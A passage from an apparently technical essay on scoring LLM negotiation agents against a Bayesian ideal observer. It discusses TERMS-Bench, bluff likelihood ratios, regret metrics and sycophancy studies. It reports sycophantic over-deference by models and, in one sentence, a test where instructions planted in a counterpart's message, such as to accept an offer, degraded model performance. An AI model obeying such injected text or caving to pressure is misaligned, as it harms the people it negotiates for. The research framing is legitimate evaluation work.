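The formula includes the move because the same response can mean different things after different offers. In the two-buyer example, a refusal of 100 provides a lot of information about the buyer, but a refusal of 110 provides none.

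Let *V*<sub>k</sub>(*b*) be the most that the agent can earn on average from round *k* onwards if its belief state is *b*. The Bellman equation links each round to the next:

$$V_k(b) = \max_{x}\Big[\,r(b,x) + \delta \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,x)\,V_{k+1}(b_{x,o})\Big]$$

The first term, *r*, is the average gain from any deal the move brings about immediately. The second term is the continuation value, the average value of continuing, given what the agent will have learned. Its sum covers the responses that keep the negotiation going, and *δ* is the discount factor. *V* is zero after the last round, so the calculation can start there and work backwards.

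In the two-buyer example, the belief state is the single number *h*, and the value of the last round is the larger of 60 and 100*h*. Asking 100 in the first round earns an expected 100*h* in that round. With probability 1 − *h* the buyer refuses, *h* falls to zero, and the last round is worth 60, or 54 after the discount. The equation therefore gives 54 + 46*h* again.

It also shows why an offer can be worth making partly for what its refusal reveals. Suppose *h* is 0.7 and the agent first asks 100. If the buyer refuses, an agent that learned nothing from the refusal would still think the buyer could probably pay 100, so it would ask 100 again and lose the sale. It would earn 70 on average across all buyers. An agent that updates its belief lowers its price to 60 after a refusal and earns 86.2 on average, so the information in the refusal is worth 16.2.

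Information has no such value if it wouldn't change the agent's next move. When *h* is 0.5, the agent would ask 60 in the last round even without updating, so it earns 77 either way. Opening at 100 is still right, but only because the agent gets a second chance to sell.

### The reference policy in TERMS-Bench

Zhang and colleagues compute their reference policy by backward induction on a much larger problem. They divide the counterpart's possible types into a grid, with reservation prices 50 apart, five levels of urgency and three stances. This gives about 300 types, and the belief state consists of a probability for each one.

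The belief state isn't enough to choose a move, because the simulated counterpart also reacts to how the agent has been bargaining. Against an agent that has made large concessions, for example, it concedes less itself. Two agents with the same beliefs but different histories may therefore have different best moves. So the reference policy also depends on:

- which side opened;
- the agent's last three prices;
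- the counterpart's last two prices;
- three measures of the agent's recent behaviour, namely the average size of its concessions, their speed after subtracting any reversals, and whether it has barely moved since its previous offer.

The agent can see all of this, so it needs Bayes' rule only to infer the type. Its past prices also limit what it can do next, because the protocol forbids it to take back a concession.

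After each response, the update multiplies the probabilities of the counterpart's action (accepting, leaving or making a counter-offer), the price it named, and the sentiment and posture behind its message. A simulated seller never asks for less than its limit, so an asking price of 400 rules out every type with a limit above 400. The simulator varies how harshly each counterpart opens, which makes the opening price less informative. Since this harshness has no effect on later rounds, Zhang and colleagues don't add it to the types, but average over nine levels of it when they interpret the first price.

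Besides seeing the sentiment and posture directly, the reference policy has the correct counterpart family's settings built into its initial beliefs and update formulas. The benchmark has six such families, which differ in how they react to concessions and in what their messages reveal, and the agent isn't told which one it faces. Without this advantage, the reference policy would have to treat the family as another unknown and track about 1,800 combinations instead of 300.

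At each turn, the policy compares three kinds of move. Accepting is worth the agent's gain at the counterpart's current price. Leaving is worth zero. The value of an offer at price *p* is

$$\sum_{t} b(t)\Big[a_t\,u(p) + (1-a_t)(1-\omega_t)\,W_t\Big]$$

where *a*<sub>t</sub> is the probability that type *t* accepts, *u*(*p*) is the agent's gain at that price, and *ω*<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the counterpart leaves if it doesn't accept. *W*<sub>t</sub> is the average value of the next round after a counter-offer from that type. A counterpart that leaves adds nothing to the sum, but it uses up some of the probability.

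Suppose a buyer with a limit of 400 faces an asking price of 300, so accepting is worth 100. An offer of 250 has a 40% chance of acceptance, a 10% chance of driving the seller away, and a 50% chance of drawing a counter-offer, after which carrying on is worth 90 on average. The offer is worth 0.4 × 150 + 0.5 × 90 = 105, so the buyer should make it. If carrying on were worth only 75, the offer would be worth 97.5, and the buyer should accept 300.

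The chance of losing the counterpart has to be calculated for each type before averaging. Suppose half the types would certainly accept an offer, and the other half would never accept it and would leave 40% of the time. The true chance of losing the counterpart is 20%. Averaging the rates first would give a 50% chance of refusal and a 20% chance of leaving after a refusal, which multiply to 10%. This result is too low because the types that refuse are the same ones that leave.

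In Zhang et al.'s formula, the number of steps is proportional to the number of rounds, price levels, possible responses (counter-offers with their cues) and settings of the history measures, and to the square of the number of types. With ten rounds, 50 price levels, 300 types and 450 possible responses, this comes to about 20 billion steps for each history setting. Zhang et al. consider this manageable on a single machine and save time by storing the results of repeated calculations and dropping beliefs with negligible probability.

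The result is still approximate because the agent's prices and the counterpart's types both come from grids. For example, a buyer's true limit may be 430 when the nearest types have limits of 400 and 450. If the agent assigns a high probability to the 450 type and asks for 450, the buyer will refuse.

The beliefs are a harder problem. Even if every probability had to be a multiple of 0.1, there would be about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways to distribute them over 300 types, so no computer can solve the equation for each one. Zhang and colleagues say they solve it on a discretised belief space, but they specify only the grid of types and not the beliefs they chose, so it is hard to judge how far the computed policy falls short of the optimum.

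Approximating the reference policy also weakens their claim that the gap between that policy and an agent is an upper bound on what the agent could have gained. The claim holds for the exact solution, which has at least as much information as the agent and makes the best use of it. An approximate policy may earn less than the exact solution, so the measured gap could be too small.

When Zhang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.7 the counterpart's actual type, it earned more than the reference policy. This is weak evidence of an error in the computation, because the model had information that the reference policy lacks. It would be more worrying if a model beat the reference policy with only the usual information, but none of the 13 models did so on average.

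## When a counterpart's insistence should change the offer

Suppose a seller asks 100 and the buyer refuses, calling the price absurd. If every buyer would do the same, the seller learns nothing about this buyer's limit, however forceful the refusal is. A refusal is evidence of a low limit only as far as buyers with low limits refuse more often than buyers with high ones. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

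$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{low limit})}{P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{high limit})}$$

Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds times the ratio. If the odds of a low limit were 1 to 4 and the ratio is 2, the new odds are 2 to 4.

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If the ratio is below 1, insistence is evidence of a high limit. This could happen if buyers who can barely afford the item leave quietly while richer ones stay to haggle. The same test works for threats, pleas and claims about money.

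### A buyer who may be bluffing

In the two-buyer example, *h* is the probability that the buyer's limit is 100 and not 60. Suppose now that a buyer with a limit of 100 refuses 100 in the first round with probability *b*, the bluffing rate, but accepts it in the last round. A buyer with a limit of 60 always refuses 100. The likelihood ratio is then 1/*b*, and the probability that a buyer who refused can pay 100 is

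$$h' = \frac{hb}{hb + (1-h)}$$

Let *h* be 0.8. If *b* is 0.1, then out of 100 buyers, 80 can pay 100, and 8 of those 80 bluff. The other 20 all refuse, so 8 of the 28 refusals are bluffs. The posterior *h′* is therefore 0.29, and the seller should drop to 60. If *b* is 0.5, 40 of the 60 refusals are bluffs, so *h′* is 0.67 and the seller should ask 100 again.

| Bluffing rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the high limit after a refusal | Average last-round earnings at 100 | Best last price |
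|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.29 | 28.6 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.50 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.375 | 2.67 | 0.60 | 60 | 60 or 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 80 | 100 |

The best price switches where the posterior reaches 0.6, the earlier last-round threshold, which happens at a bluffing rate of 0.375. The seller should therefore concede only if low-limit buyers refuse at least 2.67 times as often as high-limit buyers. A seller who starts out more confident needs stronger evidence, so with *h* at 0.9 the ratio must be at least 6. With *h* at 0.6 or below, the seller should cut the price after any refusal, because it had no reason to ask 100 in the last round even before the refusal.

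Mistakenly conceding when the bluffing rate *b* is 0.5 loses 6.7 on average, while mistakenly holding when *b* is 0.1 loses 31.4. A seller who thinks these two rates equally likely should use their average, 0.3, and concede. Here the bluffing rate is part of the counterpart model, whereas in an equilibrium the buyer's incentives determine it.

### Repetition, anger, deadlines and budgets

Suppose *b* is 0.5 and the buyer, after refusing, writes twice more that 100 is impossible. If buyers who decide to bluff always keep it up, both kinds of buyer are equally likely to send these messages, and the posterior probability that the buyer can pay stays at 0.67. An agent that treated the refusal and the two messages as three independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 2, would arrive at 0.33 and wrongly cut its price. But the cut would be right if half of the remaining bluffers backed down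 at each message, because only 10 of the original 40 bluffers would still be insisting, alongside 20 buyers who can't pay. So the ideal observer should treat repetition as evidence of a low limit only if it believes that bluffers give up sooner than buyers with low limits.

Anger counts as evidence of a low limit only if buyers who can't pay get angry more often than buyers who can. In the TERMS-Bench simulator of Zhang and colleagues, pressure in a message can reveal an aggressive stance, which is drawn separately from the limit. The ideal observer should therefore expect slower concessions from an angry counterpart, but not a lower limit. (All 13 models took less surplus when messages carried informative cues of this kind.)

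Anger can still justify a concession if angry buyers are more likely to walk out. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) assigned emotions to language-model negotiators, and 87.19% of negotiations with an angry buyer ended in rejection and only 0.39% in acceptance. Because the buyers were language models, these results don't show how often real buyers walk out. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and some angry buyers with a limit of 100 would leave rather than pay 100, but would accept 60. Holding is worth 66.7 if no buyers with that limit leave, and 60 if one in ten does. If more than one in ten leave, the seller should concede, even though anger hasn't changed its estimate of the limit.

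A deadline can also change the seller's best price without changing its belief about the buyer's limit. Suppose *h* is 0.5, buyers accept any price within their limit, and a buyer says before the first offer that it must settle now. The seller should ask 60 if this is true, because it has only one offer, and open at 100 if it is false. The two prices earn the same when the deadline has a 63% chance of being real. If half of all buyers have a real deadline and always mention it, the claim justifies asking 60 only if fewer than 59% of the others would invent one. A real deadline may also be a reason to hold out, because an urgent buyer may pay more to settle quickly. In TERMS-Bench, urgent counterparts accept more readily and concede faster.

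A buyer loses nothing by making an unverifiable claim such as "my budget is 60." Suppose every buyer with a limit of 60 makes this claim. With *h* at 0.8, the seller should cut its last price in response only if fewer than 37.5% of buyers with a limit of 100 would make the same claim. If the buyer has already refused and every bluffer also claims a tight budget, the claim gives the seller no information beyond the refusal. Such claims deserve particular suspicion when they come from language models, given the low honesty ratings that Miceli-Barone and colleagues found for negotiators with private information.

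In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested false deadlines and invented limits. Seventeen open-weight models negotiated for a simulated person over matters such as refunds, bills and sales. Each situation came in seven versions that differed only in the counterpart's tactics. In one version, the counterpart claimed that its offer was about to expire, although its offers kept improving. In another, it invented a legal or policy cap. Both counterparts followed the same concession schedule as a cooperative one, so only their words differed.

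Neither a false deadline nor an invented limit had a measurable effect on how often the models succeeded, which was 38% of the time against the cooperative counterpart. Stonewalling lowered that rate by 9 percentage points. When the counterpart was a private individual, stonewalling meant bluffing about a final offer and abandoning the bluff after two firm rejections. The largest drop, 12 points, came from a purely verbal tactic, in which the counterpart's message contained a planted instruction, such as to accept the offer. Liu counted a success whenever a model reached the right outcome without breaking its instructions or leaking confidential facts. A model that settled for a poor price within its instructions would still have succeeded, so the test could easily miss needless concessions.

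### Checking a model against its own probabilities

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user more than the evidence warrants. Measuring it raises the same difficulty as grading a concession, because a user's opinion may be evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate sycophancy from a justified response to the user's opinion by asking models for the probability of an outcome X, given some evidence E. In one task, the models predicted how conversations, including some negotiations, would end. X might be that the speakers reach a deal, and E that both are willing to compromise. Two other tasks concerned moral judgments and social norms in different countries.

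Atwell and colleagues asked for the probability of X in three conditions:

- In the abstract condition, the prompt stated E as a fact.
- In the third-party condition, it said that a named person believed X would happen because of E.
- In the user condition, it said "I believe" in place of the name.

They also asked each model for its prior probability of X and for the probability of E if X is true and if it isn't. From these they calculated the posterior that Bayes' rule implies and compared it with the one the model stated. For example, if a model gives X a prior of 0.5, and gives E a probability of 0.8 if X is true and 0.2 if it isn't, its posterior should be 0.8. If it answers 0.9, it is off by 0.1. The method doesn't require knowing whether X is true, so it also works for moral questions.

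The models' stated posteriors were far from the implied ones even without social pressure. The root-mean-square error, an average that gives large errors extra weight, ranged from 0.197 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.454 for Mistral 7B. The table shows how far the models' beliefs shifted when the user's opinion was added, in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). A shift of 1.161 raises a probability of 50% to 76%, and 0.152 raises it to 54%.

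| Model | Shift, abstract to user | Shift, third party to user | Change in error, all cases | Change in error, over-updating | Change in error, under-updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | 1.163 | +0.059 | +0.072 | −0.200 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | 0.624 | +0.037 | +0.213 | −0.087 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 0.351 | −0.032 | +0.081 | −0.355 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.294 | 0.201 | +0.016 | +0.068 | −0.168 |
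| GPT-4o-mini | 0.398 | 0.075 | −0.012 | +0.097 | −0.104 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.069 | +0.004 | +0.032 | −0.091 |

Every model moved towards the user's opinion, and moved further than when the opinion came from a third party. But this extra shift was small for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift also appeared when the opinion came from a third party.

The effect of the user's opinion on error depended on whether the model was already under-updating or over-updating. A model under-updates if it moves less than its own probabilities imply. Suppose the implied posterior is 0.8 and the model says 0.65. If the user's opinion pushes it to 0.75, its error falls from 0.15 to 0.05, although the opinion wasn't a good reason to move. Atwell and colleagues call this "compensatory distortion". They also found that error increased for over-updating models, but they counted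 cases in which the stated posterior was already too high and the user's opinion raised it further. The error had to grow in those cases, so the only open question was by how much.

The same accident can happen in bargaining. At a bluffing rate of 0.1, an agent that learns too little from the refusal would wrongly hold at 100. If the buyer then nags it into dropping to 60, the agent ends up at the ideal observer's price. An evaluator can catch this by rerunning the conversation with a bluffing rate of 0.5, provided the agent has some way to know the rate. An agent that follows the evidence will hold, while one that gives in to nagging will concede again.

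BASIL's standard has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, the implied posterior accounts for E but not for the user's opinion, so any movement the opinion causes counts as unwarranted, as if the opinion's likelihood ratio were always 1. Second, the standard tests only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. A seller who believed that half of high-limit buyers bluff, when only a tenth do, could score perfectly and still lose 31.4 by holding. The models' numbers were also crude, with about 17% of the implied posteriors exactly 0 or 1.

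Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B on the answers that best matched its own implied posteriors. The shift from the third-party to the user condition fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the shift from the abstract to the third-party condition rose from about zero to 0.657. The trained model still moved towards the stated opinion, though it mattered much less whether that opinion was the user's or a third party's.

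### Deference to any claim in the prompt

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy is mostly a misfire of the useful ability to revise an answer when the prompt supplies new information. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions they had already answered correctly, with an added sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The sentence attributed the claim to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

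Credible sources swayed the models far more often than the user did, and the user swayed them somewhat more often than an acquaintance did. When the prompt said the source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, the models followed sources with better records more often. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. An ideal observer would move in the same direction, but these results don't show that the models moved by the right amount.

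Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, and a separate task checked that the models could take the audience into account. If the same holds in bargaining, an agent that gives in to a pushy buyer may be giving the buyer's claims too much weight rather than trying to please the buyer.

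Another comparison included questions that the models had first answered wrongly, paired with a claim that pointed to the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a trustworthy source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it barely distinguished between the user and the trustworthy source. A negotiating agent with the same habit would resist bluffs but also ignore refusals it should learn from. System prompts that warned against deferring to the user also made models less willing to follow reliable sources.

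To find out whether sycophancy and responsiveness to reliable sources share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They chose weights that seemed to support sycophantic answers and to matter little for other tasks. On new questions with familiar wording, Llama's rate of giving in to the user fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, while zeroing random weights of similar size left it at 57.4%. Both models also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when the source was correcting a mistake. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share only some of the weights they depend on.

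Some of the prompts in these tests resemble a pushy buyer's messages. Before any weights were removed, Llama gave in 57.7% of the time when users merely said they wanted a certain answer, 84.7% when they challenged its answer without giving a reason, and 89.7% when they offered a rationale. The rationales were generic sentences that could accompany almost any option, such as a claim that the wording ruled out the others. One system prompt against sycophancy cut the rate for bare wishes to 4.3% but the rate for rationales only to 79.2%. An agent with similar instructions might hold its price when a buyer says "I'd love to pay less" but lower it when a buyer falsely claims that "comparable items sell for 60".

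### From a belief to a price

Shapira and colleagues point out that we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a claim should move a model only if we know how informative the claim is, and in ordinary conversation we rarely do. A bargaining simulator has an advantage because the evaluator sets the bluffing rate. Studies of sycophancy score answers or stated beliefs, but the best concession also depends on the agent's utility and the number of rounds left.

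An agent can therefore hold the right belief and still make a bad offer. With a posterior of 0.67 in the last round, an agent that offers to meet the buyer halfway at 80 will earn 53.3 on average, less than it would earn at either 100 or 60, because buyers with a limit of 60 refuse 80 just as they refuse 100. An agent can also make the best offer with a wrong belief. If the true posterior is 0.29 and the agent believes it is 0.5, the agent still drops to 60 and loses nothing, but if it believed 0.61, it would hold at 100 and lose 31.4 on average.

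The same belief can also call for different offers. With a posterior of 0.29 and one round left, the seller should ask 60. With two rounds left and buyers who no longer bluff, it should ask 100 once more and then 60, which earns about 67. The best offer depends on the seller's attitude to risk as well. At a posterior of 0.67, holding at 100 earns more on average, but a seller whose utility is the square root of money should take the certain 60.

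A score for beliefs can reward the wrong behaviour in a negotiation. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) estimated how strongly 18 models' stated confidence in a claim follows the confidence implied by the user's question. If the slope of this relationship is near zero, the user's stance makes almost no difference. A seller with a slope of zero towards its buyer would ignore even a refusal with a likelihood ratio of 10.

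Results from TERMS-Bench suggest that this gap between beliefs and offers matters in practice. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the exact posterior in every round, it closed only 1% of the distance to the reference policy, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the posterior than without it. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models, but eight other models took a larger share of the surplus.

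## Measuring a model's deviation from the path

Once an evaluator has the ideal observer's policy, they can score a model against it in several ways, which can rank the same two offers in opposite orders. Some scores measure how far the model's prices are from the ideal ones, and others measure how much payoff the model loses because of the difference.

### Distance, agreement and regret

Let *s*<sub>k</sub> be the state of the negotiation in round *k*: the correct belief about the counterpart's type, plus anything else in the history that affects what can happen next. If the agent asks *p*<sub>k</sub> where the ideal observer would ask *p*\*(*s*<sub>k</sub>), the average distance over *n* offers is

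$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|p_k - p^{*}(s_k)\right|$$

The signed distance keeps the direction of the error:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(p^{*}(s_k) - p_k\right)$$

For a seller, a positive *C* means over-conceding and a negative *C* means under-conceding. For a buyer, the two prices swap places.

The agreement rate is the fraction of the agent's moves that belong to *X*\*(*s*<sub>k</sub>), the set of best moves in that state:

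$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[x_k \in X^{*}(s_k)\right]$$

Regret measures lost utility. Let *V*<sub>k</sub>(*s*) be the value of playing ideally from state *s* onwards, and *Q*<sub>k</sub>(*s*, *x*) the value of making move *x* first and playing ideally after that. The regret of one move is

$$\rho_k = V_k(s_k) - Q_k(s_k, x_k)$$

If *J*(*π*) is a policy's average payoff, the regret of the agent's whole policy is *J*(*π*\*) − *J*(*π*), and its share of the reference's surplus is *J*(*π*)/*J*(*π*\*).

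The table shows these scores for the opening offer in the two-buyer example. The buyer's limit is 100 or 60 with equal probability, and the buyer accepts anything within it. The ideal observer asks 100 and then 60, which earns 77. Each row assumes that the agent plays the second round perfectly.

| Opening price | Signed distance | Average earnings | Regret | Share of the reference's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
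| 100 | 0 | 77 | 0 | 100% |
| 95 | 5 | 74.5 | 2.5 | 97% |
| 105 | −5 | 54 | 23 | 70% |
| 61 | 39 | 57.5 | 19.5 | 75% |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 17 | 78% |

Opening at 95 and opening at 105 are equally far from the ideal price of 100, but they lose different amounts. At 95, the agent gives up 5 to the half of buyers who would have paid 100, so it loses 2.5 on average. At 105, every buyer refuses, and the best the agent can then do is ask 60, which is worth 54. The agent therefore loses 23, as it would by opening at 101, and this is more than it loses by opening at 60. Signed distances can also cancel. An agent that opens at 95 half the time and 105 the other half has an average signed distance of zero but an average regret of 12.75.

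The abrupt change at 100 occurs because there are only two possible limits. If the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the seller has one offer, the regret is exactly (*p* − 1/2)². An error of 0.1 in either direction then reduces average earnings by 4% from their maximum, and an error of 0.2 reduces them by 16%. Distance from the best offer therefore ranks offers correctly, but it understates how much worse the larger error is.

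Agreement rates can also mislead. A seller who asks 99 and then 59 never matches the ideal observer but loses only 0.95, while a seller who asks 100 and then 61 matches it on two thirds of its moves but loses 27, because no remaining buyer will pay 61. Distance also has no natural value when the agent accepts an offer that the ideal observer would have countered, whereas regret can be calculated for every kind of move.

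Regret depends on the scale of the prices, so a regret of 5 is small for a house but large for a bag of rice. Dividing the model's surplus by the reference's surplus removes the scale, but a high share may only mean that the negotiation was easy. For example, a seller who asks 60 at once, without trying to find the richer buyers, still gets 78% of the reference's surplus. To compute the share over many negotiations, an evaluator should divide the model's total surplus by the reference's total surplus, because the share is undefined in any single negotiation where the reference earns nothing.

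An agent's share of the reference's surplus has to account for the deals it misses. Zhang and colleagues describe their version of this measure as perfectly correlated with the surplus an agent takes in the deals it closes, but their results contradict this. GPT-4o-mini took more surplus in closed deals than the rule that concedes 10% each time (36% against 31%), but its share of the reference's surplus was lower (22% against 33%) because it missed nearly half of the possible deals.

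"Regret" can also refer to a different standard. In a part of TERMS-Bench that models a merchant's profits, Zhang and colleagues' "regret rate" compares the agent's profit with the best feasible profit in each scenario, which is a form of hindsight grading.

### Scoring each move where the agent made it

Comparing every offer with an ideal path computed once fails as soon as the agent leaves that path. Suppose that the probability of the high limit is 0.7. The ideal path is still 100 and then 60. An agent that opens at 105 learns nothing from the refusal, so the probability stays at 0.7 and the best last price is now 100, which earns 70 on average. Measured against the original path, a second price of 100 looks 40 too high, and a second price of 60 looks correct even though it earns 10 less on average.

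The evaluator has to recompute the ideal move in every state the agent reaches. TERMS-Bench forbids a seller to raise its price, so after a seller offers 60, the ideal next move is the best one still allowed. Backward induction can find these moves because it can assign values to states that ideal play would never reach.

Regrets computed in this way add up to the total:

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\pi) = E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k}\delta^{k-1}\rho_k\Big]$$

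The subscript *π* means the average is over the negotiations the agent itself would have, and *δ* is the discount factor. Researchers call this identity the performance difference lemma. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002).

The proof in *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) uses a telescoping sum. The regret of a move is the value of the current state, minus the immediate gain, minus the discounted average value of the next state. The next state's value appears with a plus sign in the following round's regret, so these terms cancel in the sum. The total regret is therefore the value of the first state minus the agent's earnings.

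The two-buyer example can be used to check that the regrets from each round add up to the agent's total loss. Suppose the agent asks 105 and then 100, and both limits are equally likely. The first offer has a regret of 23. In the second round, asking 100 earns 50 on average, while asking 60 would earn 60, so the regret is 10, or 9 after discounting. The regrets sum to 32. Calculated directly, the agent sells only to the richer half of buyers, at a price worth 90 after discounting, so it earns 45 on average. This is 32 less than the baseline of 77.

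The evaluator can divide the same total among the moves in more than one way. The lemma holds for any two policies, so the evaluator can swap their roles and ask what the agent would gain by making one ideal move and then returning to its own policy. Suppose this agent always asks 100 in the second round. Replacing its first offer with 100 would raise its earnings from 45 to 50, and then replacing its second with 60 would add 27. The total is still 32, but most of it now falls on the second offer. In practice I would use the first division, because it needs only the moves the agent made, whereas the second requires knowing what the agent would have done in states it never reached.

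### Errors of belief and errors of action

A bad offer can come from a wrong belief or from poor use of a correct one. Let *b* be the correct belief, and let *x̂* be the best move for someone who held the agent's belief instead. The regret of the agent's move *x* then splits into two parts:

$$V(b) - Q(b,x) = \big[V(b) - Q(b,\hat{x})\big] + \big[Q(b,\hat{x}) - Q(b,x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss from the agent's belief, and the second is the loss from acting badly on that belief. Suppose that in the last round the correct probability of the high limit is 0.5, but the agent believes it is 0.7 and asks 90. The best price is 60, which earns 60. If the probability were 0.7, the best price would be 100, but at the correct probability that price earns only 50, so the loss from the belief is 10. Asking 90 earns 45, so the loss from the action is another 5. If the agent had asked 60 despite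 its belief, the second term would have been −10 and the two mistakes would have cancelled.

To use this formula, an evaluator needs to know what the agent believes. Zhang and colleagues let models report an estimate of the counterpart's type. They then average the absolute error in the reservation price (as a fraction of the price range), the absolute error in urgency, and a Brier score for stance, defined here as half the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth. All three errors compare the report with the true type, so even an ideal observer would not score zero. With no evidence about stance, it would give each of the three stances a probability of one third and get a Brier score of one third. A fairer measure would subtract the error of the exact posterior for the same history.

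A model's reported belief may also differ from the one that guides its offers. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested for such a gap in medical diagnosis by asking models for the probability of a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient.

Their first test checks whether information that affects a model's decisions is missing from its reports. For example, if a model asks for 100 more often when the buyer can pay 100, even among negotiations where it reports a 50% chance of the high limit, its offers contain information that its reports leave out. The second test checks whether, as the model reports a higher probability of a condition, its choices shift towards actions that work better when that condition is present. Neither test assumes a particular utility function.

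Yamin and colleagues found that the reports were imperfect summaries of the information behind the decisions, although the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. Passing the first test proves little on its own, because an agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would also pass. In a negotiation, the evaluator would have to compare offers made from similar positions. Buyers who are still refusing in later rounds tend to have lower limits, so a model that simply lowers its asking price over time could seem to be using information missing from its reports.

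*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probability at which a model switches between actions with the threshold implied by its instructions. Capable models' reported probabilities were informative, but the models did not always act as those probabilities and the stated rule implied. More capable models came significantly closer to doing so. In the last round of the two-buyer example, the switch from 60 to 100 should come at a probability of 0.6. If a model switches at 0.75, it may be risk-averse or it may report probabilities that are too high, and an evaluator can't tell which from the switching point alone.

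There is also some evidence that models fail to use information they have. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that moved around simple grid worlds described in text. They estimated the models' beliefs from reports and internal activations, which often gave more reliable information about the state and the value of actions than the models' behaviour did. They caution that these measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

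In TERMS-Bench, a model gives its belief in the same reply as its offer, so one may influence the other. Yamin and colleagues avoid this by asking for each in a separate conversation. I would treat TERMS-Bench's reports as useful evidence about a model's beliefs, but not rely on them alone to separate belief from action.

### The three information conditions in TERMS-Bench

Instead of relying on reports, an evaluator can change what the model knows and see whether it earns more. Zhang and colleagues did this under three conditions:

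- In the base condition, the model draws its own conclusions from prices and messages.
- In the posterior condition, it also receives a summary of the exact posterior in every round. The summary gives the mean and a 90% interval for the counterpart's limit, the probabilities of each urgency level and stance, and a measure of the overall uncertainty.
- In the revealed-type condition, it learns the counterpart's true type.

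If *U* is average utility and *U*\* is the reference policy's, the gap splits as follows:

$$U^{*} - U_{base} = (U_{post} - U_{base}) + (U_{type} - U_{post}) + (U^{*} - U_{type})$$

Zhang and colleagues call the three terms inference, uncertainty and control. The control term is meant to isolate failures to bargain well once the type is no longer hidden.

The control term doesn't reliably measure pricing mistakes, as a flawless agent in the two-buyer example shows. With both limits equally likely, this agent earns 77 in the base condition and 77 when given the posterior. When it knows the type, it asks each buyer for exactly that buyer's limit and earns 80. The reference earns 77. The inference term is therefore 0, the uncertainty term is 3 and the control term is −3, although neither the agent nor the reference has made a mistake. An agent that lost 3 through poor pricing after learning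 the type would get a control term of 0.

The same mismatch appears in the appendices by Zhang and colleagues. They describe the conditions as a nested ladder that ends with the reference policy, but that policy acts on a posterior over types and is never given the true type, so the last step removes information. Even if the reference policy has no fault, this could explain why Claude Opus 4.7's control term is about −31% of its gap.

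The reference still has two other advantages, the hidden cues and the rules by which each type behaves, which the model has to infer. The control term combines the benefit of having the type, the loss from not having the rules and the loss from actual bargaining mistakes.

A second reference that is also given the type would remove the first of these. In the two-buyer example it would earn 80, so the flawless agent's control loss would be 0 and the clumsy agent's would be 3. It would also be easier to compute, because there would be no beliefs about the type to track.

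This second reference could also help detect errors in the computation, since no model should beat it on average. There is some reason to check for errors, because the reference's grid of about 300 types, with limits 50 apart, implies a price range of about 1,000, while Zhang and colleagues give the synthetic range as 100 and the median zone of agreement as about 25 wide. The figures may come from different versions of the simulator. If they come from the same version, the grid has only two or three possible limits, which is too coarse to locate most zones of agreement.

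The inference term also needs to be interpreted with caution, because the exact posterior uses the hidden cues. Supplying it gives the model new information as well as correcting its reasoning. The summary can also mislead a model that reads it carelessly. In the two-buyer example, a last offer at the mean limit of 80 earns 40, while the best offer earns 60. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a small inference term doesn't prove that a model's own beliefs were good. Knowing the type may be of little use against that counterpart, or the model may not know how to turn the posterior into a price.

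### Ties, luck and confidence intervals

Some of a model's apparent deviations are harmless. If the probability of the high limit is 0.61 in the last round, asking 100 earns 61 on average and asking 60 earns 60. Choosing the lower price gives up only 1 in expected earnings, and a slightly different prior would make it the better choice. An evaluator who reports an agreement rate should therefore count any move whose regret is below a stated tolerance as agreement. The tolerance should be at least as large as the numerical error in the reference.

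Near-ties cause a different problem when the evaluator estimates the value of each move by simulation. Suppose ten moves are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average, so any move the agent makes will seem to have a regret of about 1.5. One remedy is to choose the best move with one set of simulations and estimate its value with another.

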